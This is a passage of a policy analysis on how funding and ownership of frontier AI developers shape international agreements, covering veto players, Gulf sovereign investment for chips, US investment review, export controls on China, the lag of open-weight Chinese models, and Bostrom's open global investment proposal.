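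High costs also bring in parties whose consent an agreement may need. The political scientist George Tsebelis called such parties veto players, and argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that adding them can make change harder but never easier. Suppose governments would accept only a pause of at least six months, and developers would accept up to twelve, so any length from six to twelve months would satisfy both. If the developers also need the consent of a lender who will wait only four months for payment, no length satisfies everyone. A lender willing to wait eighteen months would change nothing, because the developers' own limit is tighter. A new party's terms therefore matter as much as the number of parties.

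If six developers can each decide alone, there are six vetoes. If there are three developers and each needs the consent of a different lender and a different chip supplier, there are nine. If all three use the same lender and the same supplier, there are only five, so common funders could simplify a negotiation even if they didn't make the race less intense.

Few of Anthropic's funders have a legal veto. But a developer that wanted to postpone rent payments would need its landlord's agreement, and a government that supplies its chips or hosts its data centres could make its own demands. This leverage would matter much more for an agreement to pause development than for one to report incidents. A pause long enough to threaten the developer's payments would involve all its lenders, while it can start reporting incidents without asking any of them.

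Negotiators can sometimes offer a party something in exchange for its consent. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes pacts in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. When the rewards of leading are high, these pacts can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. Lenders would want money rather than discoveries, so a pause that needed their consent might also need someone to compensate them.

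## States that exchange capital for chips and influence

Most of the foreign governments that help pay for frontier AI have no frontier developer of their own. But the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Singapore have large sovereign wealth funds that can buy stakes in American developers. CFA Institute's *The rise of sovereign wealth funds in private markets* (2026) describes such funds as seeking both to earn a return and to serve national aims. In AI, those aims often include getting advanced chips, building data centres at home and gaining some influence over how the technology develops. Developers can't promise investor states the chips, because American export rules determine who may buy the best ones, so these states also bargain with the US government.

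### How Abu Dhabi got its chips

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and richest emirate, has gone furthest in exchanging capital for chips and influence. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, it decided it needed an AI fund, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The fund, MGX, began work in 2024. Its founding partners were Mubadala, a $385 billion state fund, and G42, the country's main AI and cloud computing company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs MGX, which buys shares in American developers, and controls G42, which needs American chips.

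MGX invested in the three developers that were raising the most money. In 2026 it joined xAI's $20 billion round in January, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. These totals include all investors, so MGX's own share was smaller.

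MGX announced on 1 July that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, above its $45 billion target (The National, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, 2026). Abu Dhabi had usually invested its own oil wealth. This fund also took money from pension funds, other institutions and neighbouring states' funds (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026). Abu Dhabi can now direct more money than it contributes, but it has less freedom to use the investments for diplomacy, because a pension fund that joined for the returns would have reason to object if MGX gave some of them up for diplomatic ends.

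Even a fund this large could buy only a small part of a frontier developer. If MGX had put all $49 billion into Anthropic at the May valuation of $965 billion, it would have owned about 5%. After the listing, that stake would have given it at most about 2.5% of the votes on most matters, because the founders' special share carries 50.1%.

The chips came through a separate negotiation. Emirati officials had been lobbying for them since the last two years of the Biden administration. When President Trump visited in May 2025, the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. For comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of that year. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help run it. The governments reserved its computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the US Department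 of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, The National (2025) reported. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost roughly $190 billion.

The first chips took a year to arrive. Then, in July 2026, the Commerce Department let the UAE's government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also promises favourable review of licence applications involving MGX. *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, lists OpenAI and xAI among the eight companies, but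 not Anthropic.

It is hard to tell how much of this the UAE's money bought. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, writes in Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* that the chips depend on a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. But the rule also cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Saudi Arabia is also rich, but it isn't in the favoured group of countries that the UAE joined, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). The UAE's money may have persuaded the United States to consider its case, but its help in the war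 seems to have decided the outcome.

Some Democrats in Congress suspect that the administration allowed the chip exports in return for an investment in a Trump family company. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the official who oversees export controls told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives. A later administration could reverse the decision, whatever the reason for it.

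### What Washington wanted

American officials worry most that China will get the chips, or use them remotely. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. It covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

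In February 2026, G42 said it would build a system that uses cryptography to track who is using its American chips, so that American officials could check for themselves. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that the UAE had also worked to address American concerns about particular transactions with China (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

This tracking could also help governments check a limit on frontier training, since G42, a company close to one government, has offered to let another government look inside its data centres. But G42's system is a pilot designed to catch unauthorised users, so an authorised user could train a dangerous model without triggering it, and other countries have not been promised access to the results.

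G42 and Core42 will lose their approved status after 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or the Commerce Department approves them again. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control specialists said they had never seen such a clause. Becoming a U.S. company could mean registering G42 in an American state, selling a majority stake to American investors, or putting its most sensitive operations under a separate board. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan to make G42 mostly American-owned, according to the Journal's sources.

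Becoming an American company would undermine part of G42's business, which is selling "sovereign AI" that is supposed to give governments legal and political control over the computing they rent. An American company has to hand over data when American police have a warrant, even if it stores the data abroad. Abu Dhabi may have to choose between controlling its most important AI company and keeping it supplied with chips.

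According to EnterpriseAM, the UAE has some leverage because it invests in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI while AI supports much of the American stock market. That leverage was weak while investors wanted more Anthropic shares than were for sale. But the Emirati fund MGX plans to invest about $10 billion a year, and losing that money would hurt a developer much more in a weak market.

### What other states bought

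Qatar and Singapore have mainly bought shares. Anthropic had ignored Middle Eastern state money until the Qatar Investment Authority joined its $13 billion round in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The Qatari fund also joined the next two rounds, Darasha reported for the news site Zawya. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, co-led the $65 billion round in May 2026, and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, took part. Anthropic (2026) did not mention chips or data centres for either country when it announced that round.

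Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund is backing Helix Digital Infrastructure, a $10 billion venture with Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and the power company Vistra, Semafor reported. Helix plans to build data centres, power plants and transmission lines for hyperscalers, so Kuwait would earn money from AI infrastructure whichever developer uses it.

Saudi Arabia is trying to build a domestic AI industry. Its Public Investment Fund set up Humain in 2025 and owns all of it. Humain has data-centre deals with xAI and others, and aims to have about 6 gigawatts of capacity by 2034. Cyprus Mail reports that another state fund made Humain a non-binding offer of up to $1.2 billion towards 250 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate implies that 250 megawatts would cost about $9.5 billion, including chips, so the offer would cover at most about an eighth of the cost.

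Japan and South Korea promised far larger sums in exchange for lower tariffs. In 2025 trade deals, Japan pledged $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion, and the United States set tariffs of 15% on most of their goods instead of the 25% Trump had threatened. Both countries signed memorandums that let the American president choose the projects, which can be in AI, energy, medicines or shipbuilding. The two sides split the proceeds equally up to an agreed amount, after which the United States keeps 90%. South Korea negotiated a limit of $20 billion a year on its cash payments and set aside $150 billion for shipbuilding. Neither country needed to invest to get American chips, because both were already close partners under the export rules.

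| State | What it paid or promised | What it received | What control it has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | Investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI; a $1.4 trillion pledge | Advanced chips and a 5-gigawatt campus | Small stakes in developers; G42 builds the campus, but on American terms |
| Saudi Arabia | State money for Humain | Data-centre deals with xAI and others | Full ownership of Humain |
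| Kuwait | Part of the money for Helix | A share in American infrastructure | Shared with KKR, Nvidia and Vistra |
| Qatar | Investments in three Anthropic rounds | Shares | Too few votes to overrule the founders |
| Singapore | Investments in Anthropic by GIC and Temasek | Shares | Too few votes to overrule the founders |
| Japan | A $550 billion pledge | Lower tariffs and part of the proceeds | The American president chooses the projects |
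| South Korea | A $350 billion pledge | Lower tariffs and part of the proceeds | As for Japan, with a yearly limit on cash payments |

The amounts in the table aren't comparable, because pledged money may take years to arrive, and some may never arrive. But the last column shows that states have real control over the companies they own at home and very little over the American developers or projects they help to finance.

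### How American law separates money from control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases that could threaten national security. It can negotiate conditions with the buyer, and the president can block a purchase or force the buyer to sell. For most of its history, the committee could act only when a foreign investor gained control of an American business. In 2018, Congress extended its powers to smaller investments in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier AI developer would probably count as such a company.

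Under the 2018 law, the committee can review a small stake in such a company if the investor also gets any of these rights:

- access to important technical information that the company has not made public
- a seat on the board, or a right to observe its meetings or nominate a member
- a part in important decisions about the technology, other than by voting shares

A state fund that wants to avoid review therefore has good reason to give up all of them. The law also requires advance notice of some purchases, including many in which a fund at least 49% state-owned acquires 25% or more of a company's votes. A quarter of Anthropic would have cost about $240 billion in May, roughly five times the size of MGX's fund. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders generally can't tell which of these investments it has examined or what conditions it set.

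These rules make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model or steer its developer. They could also discourage a government from pressing the developer to be more careful. Suppose Singapore asked Anthropic for unpublished safety test results, or for a right to be consulted before large training runs. The test results might count as technical information, and the consultation might count as taking part in decisions. Either request could turn an ordinary investment into a national security case. A fund that mainly wanted a good return would probably not make either request, though its government could still raise the matter with the US government.

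### The United States as a shareholder

The American government may become an owner too. In 2025 it converted about $11 billion of semiconductor subsidies into nearly 10% of Intel, without taking a board seat. Trump said in June 2026 that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). In April, OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed an American sovereign wealth fund (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

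The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its latest valuation, and that other leading AI companies would do the same. The newspaper cited two people familiar with early conversations, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1–5%, so the size of the stake is less certain than the general idea, which OpenAI and Trump have both discussed in public. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration, and any deal would probably need an act of Congress.

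A 5% stake in OpenAI might affect the government's decisions less than critics fear. They object that the government would share the profits of a company it regulates. But the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American, and if a slowdown cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the loss would be $25 each. A loss that small would hardly deter a government that took the danger from AI seriously. A yearly dividend could matter more, because voters would notice if it shrank.

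The US government can also tell developers what to do without owning shares in them. Artvoice reports that it had recently delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic temporarily limit access to its most advanced models, although it owned no part of either company. A golden share, which gives its holder special powers over certain decisions, would increase the government's control more than a passive 5% stake. The government took a golden share in US Steel when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker.

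US government ownership of AI companies could be a bigger problem abroad. If the United States asked other countries to limit their chips while it owned part of OpenAI, they might suspect it of protecting its investment.

### Stable rules or faster construction

Norway's fund is still the clearest example of a state investor pressing companies on AI, but the proposal it supported at Apple, which isn't a frontier developer, was only for a report. The published conditions in the Gulf deals come mostly from Washington and concern China, security and ownership. Even the responsible AI standards of 2024 accompanied an American company's investment in an Emirati one. Anthropic expected its May round to help pay for safety research but did not say that any investor had asked for this. States may have made such requests privately, but the published terms do not tie their money to safety rules or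 an international agreement.

States that trade capital for chips could still come to support an international agreement on AI. The UAE is planning data centres that should operate for many years, but G42's permission to receive chips without a licence lasts only nine months. An agreement that settled who may have advanced chips, and what inspections they must accept in return, would make those investments much safer. MGX also owns parts of several rival developers, so Abu Dhabi has less reason than Washington or Beijing to care which one wins. The UAE has also already accepted closer scrutiny of its data centres than most states would.

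There are more immediate reasons to expect these states to push for faster construction. Abu Dhabi's campus is supposed to have its first 500 megawatts running in 2026, a tenth of the planned total. MGX is also helping to pay for data centres in France that could eventually reach 3 gigawatts, even though the UAE's ambassador says his country is "all in on American tech". Kuwait's partners in Helix need hyperscalers to keep building. For all these investors, a limit on new data centres could mean planned projects never earn anything.

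Whether a state supports a worldwide limit on construction could depend on how much it has already built. In a hypothetical example, a state plans a 5-gigawatt data center campus, and each gigawatt earns $2 billion a year after all costs. The limit would make existing capacity scarcer and raise that profit to $3 billion. If the state has built only half a gigawatt when the limit begins, it earns $1.5 billion a year instead of the $10 billion it expected. If it has built 4.5 gigawatts, it earns $13.5 billion. The state would gain from the limit once it had built more than two-thirds of the campus.

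By that reasoning, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would oppose a limit on data centres now but might accept one in the 2030s, when there would be much more computing power to control. They might accept a limit on training sooner. The Commerce Department described the Abu Dhabi campus largely as a place for American companies to serve customers across the region, and those companies could keep doing that with existing models while training slowed.

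## China, chip controls and the lower cost of catching up

China has plenty of capital, but it can't exchange it for American chips as the Gulf states do. The US government restricts chip sales to Chinese companies and limits what Americans may invest in Chinese AI. The owners of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have little or no stake in the leading Chinese startups, which include Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu). Those startups can catch up for much less than the leaders spend, so an agreement that left them out might not hold for long.

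### Separate owners

A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. For models between 10²³ and 10²⁵, investors only had to notify the Treasury. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* estimates that training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2, released that July, 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.4 × 10²⁴ for Z.ai's GLM 4.5. On compute alone, all three fell below the ban's threshold, though newer models may not. The rule also exempted publicly traded shares, so Americans could still own small stakes in MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong.

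Much of the money behind Chinese developers comes from inside China. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. Alibaba both finances Moonshot and competes with it, much as Google does with Anthropic. Three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Alibaba introduced a model that it ranked second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

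The Chinese state supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through an $8 billion fund, among other channels, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The fund is smaller than Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Beijing could provide more money, but *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) warned that a weak economy threatened the financial base of Chinese AI.

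So rivals share owners within each country, but rarely across the two countries whose agreement would matter most. Suppose a fund owns 10% of an American developer and, through the Hong Kong exchange, 0.5% of a Chinese one. If the American company slows down and loses $1 billion of profit to the Chinese one, the fund loses $100 million and gets back $5 million.

### Chips as a reason to join

Chinese developers want advanced chips, and Washington restricts access to them. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that access to these chips is a key incentive for states to join an agreement on AI. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and check whether states follow them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the states that make advanced chips would refuse to sell large numbers of them to any country that failed those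 checks. His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with international safeguards.

Belfield thinks chips could be easier to control than nuclear technology. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he looked at has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The critical chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement to control chips would need the active support of only a few governments. They could begin with a register of who owns each advanced chip, using reports from six companies, and then add audits and on-chip security features. They would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the last phase.

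The number of suppliers shows how easily governments can stop sales now, but not how long they can keep doing so. If China had one capable supplier of its own at each step, it could ignore the scheme, however few suppliers there were elsewhere.

Belfield also argues that states can't avoid chip controls by stockpiling, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. But at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, a chip keeps about half its value after two years, so a country that stockpiled chips and then broke its promises would fall behind only gradually.

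The United States has already used chip sales to China as a bargaining tool, though not to make AI safer. In 2025 it reversed a ban on Nvidia's H20, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. In January 2026 it made it possible to export the more powerful H200 under conditions listed in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. For example, the computing power sold to China cannot exceed half of what is sold to American customers for domestic use. According to the text in the Federal Register, sellers must also show that the chips will not go to military users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. None of these measures offers Chinese developers more chips in return for testing their models or slowing down.

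Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. Access to chips would then mainly reward large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. His scheme would still offer China a way to regain access, and he points out that the controls in force when he wrote offered none.

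### Renting the chips China can't buy

For several years, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. A US Commerce Department rule closed much of this route on 19 November 2026 by requiring a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides more than a set amount of advanced computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

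National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that data centres sharing a workload count together towards the limit, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting one job among several sites. Most shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the user is an American company. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The Commerce Department will judge each application separately.

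The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, or about 40% of its theoretical maximum. Training Kimi K2 on 750 of them would take:

3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

By the same calculation, training Grok 4 would take about 53 years. xAI released the model in the same month as Kimi K2 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations to train it. Without a licence, Moonshot can still use rented foreign chips for experiments and smaller models, but probably not to train a flagship model that competes with the leading American ones.

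Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers providers outside China. If it loses access to those providers entirely, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. These estimates come from one unnamed person who knows the company's operations, and they describe the worst case, since the Commerce Department may grant some licences. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe, but the new rule applies there too.

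The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover computing services. The department also backed a bill that would have given it more authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. Anyone challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

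### Why the threat may weaken

Each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend processors, and Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model entirely on them, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the controls to widen the American lead in the near term, but he said the shift to Chinese hardware could make China less vulnerable later.

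In a hypothetical example, a dollar buys 100 units of computing on Nvidia's chips and 40 on Huawei's, so China would gain 60 units per dollar by joining an agreement that gave it access to Nvidia's chips. If Huawei's chips improve to 80 units per dollar and Nvidia's stay at 100, the gain falls to 20. If Beijing also thinks there is an even chance that a later US president will withdraw access, the expected gain falls to 10. Beijing could reasonably fear this after the policy changes of 2025 and 2026.

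Belfield anticipated this objection in 2024, answering that existing controls already encourage smuggling and domestic production, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports him so far. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. Moonshot would not expect such a long delay if Chinese chips were good and plentiful enough. But Triolo also called 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, Washington will get less in return for chips in 2030 than it could get now.

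The US government can also threaten sanctions, but American companies have reasons to oppose them. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of misusing Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The White House also hinted it might stop American companies from using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting models that anyone can download, according to @IT. They included Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as Google and OpenAI, which sell competing models.

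### Why following costs less than leading

Matching the world's best AI model a few months after it was built costs much less than building it. The high cost of frontier AI may therefore limit the number of developers less than Belfield assumes when he writes that training runs will soon be out of reach for start-ups. Moonshot is a start-up, yet its Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model capability when it appeared. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources.

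Epoch AI's figures suggest how quickly the compute needed to match a given model falls. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 scored about 134 on Epoch's capability index and took an estimated 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Nine months later, the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about 135 with a ninth of that compute. Developers outside China have made similar gains. Google's Gemma 2 27B, released 15 months after GPT-4, slightly outscored it with a tenth of the compute.

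Cheaper chips add a smaller saving. Cottier and colleagues' rate of improvement implies that computing on new chips becomes about 21% cheaper in nine months. If Moonshot could have bought the same chips as Anthropic at the same prices, it would have paid:

(1 ÷ 9) × 0.79 ≈ 9% of Anthropic's cost

Most of that saving comes from needing less compute. Some of the reduction is probably due to better algorithms, and some may be due to data from other companies' models. The 9% covers only the final training run, not the experiments both companies ran beforehand.

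A follower can also run fewer experiments because it already knows that an approach works. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later. DeepSeek had to work out much of the method itself, but it knew from o1-preview that the approach was worth trying. When developers publish their methods, followers can skip even more experiments. Followers still have to do research, though. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs used less than a quarter of research computing.

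Followers can also train on the answers of a leader's model, a technique called distillation. It helps most with post-training, the stage that improves how a finished base model performs particular tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's architecture.

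American developers have since made distillation harder. The Business Times reports that their safeguards are part of the reason Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, which may now slip into 2027. Moonshot has responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to one of the newspaper's sources. A leading developer that protects its models' outputs from distillation therefore gains little time if its rivals don't do the same.

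### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of how far followers trail come from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese, partly because Chinese developers lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. Publishing the weights lets companies elsewhere run the models instead.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score and uses it to calculate how long open models take to match the best closed ones. The average was three months in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average of four months since January 2026 (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

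Sebastian Raschka, a language model researcher, uses one fixed version of another index to compare models released years apart. He takes an open model's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day it came out. By 3 December 2026 it was still the best open model but was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. Amazon's Ergo, a new American open model, was 175 days behind.

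Longer gaps between releases can therefore leave a developer much further behind. A developer that is two months behind at each release and releases every six months will be eight months behind just before its next model. With a year between releases, it will be 14 months behind. Other developers' models would fill some of the gap, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models if the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation both work.

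The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may make followers look closer than they are.

Mozilla instead compared the length of tasks that models complete successfully half the time. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also found that the task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its data end before the November chip rule.

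The lag may be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's method to cybersecurity tests alone and finds that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. The model was about four months behind frontier models on 70 short tasks and about seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole computer networks. AISI is less confident in the second result because that test used fewer scenarios. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

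Not every test shows a longer lag in cybersecurity than in overall capability. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier, and about as capable in cybersecurity as one from four months earlier.

### How long a limit on the leaders would last

If the biggest American developers agreed to train nothing more capable than their current models, and nobody else joined, followers would probably match those models within three to nine months. Customers might start switching sooner. In June 2026, use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, tripled, while use of American models grew by two-thirds, according to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

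Followers would find it harder to go beyond the limit than to reach it, because past that point they would have no better model to distil and no successful example to copy. They would have to pay for their own failed experiments. The measured lags show how quickly followers can catch up with a moving leader, but they are weak evidence of how quickly followers could take the lead.

Still, leading would become cheaper. In another hypothetical example, the next step beyond the limit costs $1 billion and a follower can afford $100 million. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 15 months, as it did between GPT-4 and Gemma 2 27B, the follower can afford that step after 15 months. If progress is half as fast because the leaders have stopped contributing, the wait is 30 months. At the faster rate, chip controls that doubled the follower's price for compute would add less than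 five months. Controls that kept it from getting enough chips at any price could delay it much longer.

To keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, governments would therefore have to lower any limit on training compute over time. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, and expects regulators to raise it so that it continues to cover only the few largest models. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to monitor the most advanced models, but the threshold was already about 33 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.

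The agreement would need China's government, which has more power than any foreign government over Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It would also need the companies that make Chinese chips, and data-centre operators in the countries where Chinese developers rent capacity. American and European developers of open-weight models would have to join too, since anyone can copy the weights once they are public. Governments could still watch the data centres that run the largest open-weight models, which need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips.

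Some Chinese companies have taken part in discussions about international coordination. In November 2026 a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). The report calls for joint safety evaluations, shared ways to verify commitments and coordinated rules for open models. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to it, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not listed as contributors. The report does not bind any company or government.

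Washington would probably have to offer Beijing chips in return for joining an agreement, and those chips would help China catch up faster if it later left. Rented computing is safer to offer, because a data centre in Malaysia or Europe can cut off a customer immediately, while chips already in China would keep working for years. The November rule lets the Commerce Department license this access case by case, so the department could make safety tests or limits on training a condition of access.

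## Opening ownership to foreign investors

Washington could also offer Beijing shares in American developers. Unlike chips, shares would give a rival a reason to want those developers to succeed. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the race model with Armstrong and Shulman, built a proposal around this idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He suggests that companies should develop artificial general intelligence while people, funds and governments worldwide own shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

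Bostrom doesn't claim much confidence in the model. He thinks the present situation roughly resembles it, and he set it out for comparison with proposals to nationalise AI or hand it to an international body.

### Shares, votes and a ceiling

Bostrom imagines a listed company with three classes of shares. All of them pay a part of the profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. He chose the numbers only to show that a company can separate profits from votes. In an invented case where 90% of the shares are Class A, the votes divide like this:

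| Class | Votes per share | Part of the company | Part of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Bostrom suggests reserving the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C shares perhaps going to founders and other key parties. Voting rights would then be a reward for countries that join an agreement, much as chips would be in Belfield's scheme. The United States could also offer Class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports.

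Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% of the company for any one country. Few could afford that much. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion after its second day of trading, according to Hughes's *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*. At that price, 20% would have cost $300 billion, more than a sixth of Norway's fund, which Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* puts at $1.7 trillion. A ceiling on ownership also does little to limit control. In the example above, a country with 20% of the company in Class A shares would have 1.7% of the votes, while a country with 0.2% of the company in Class C shares would have 17%.

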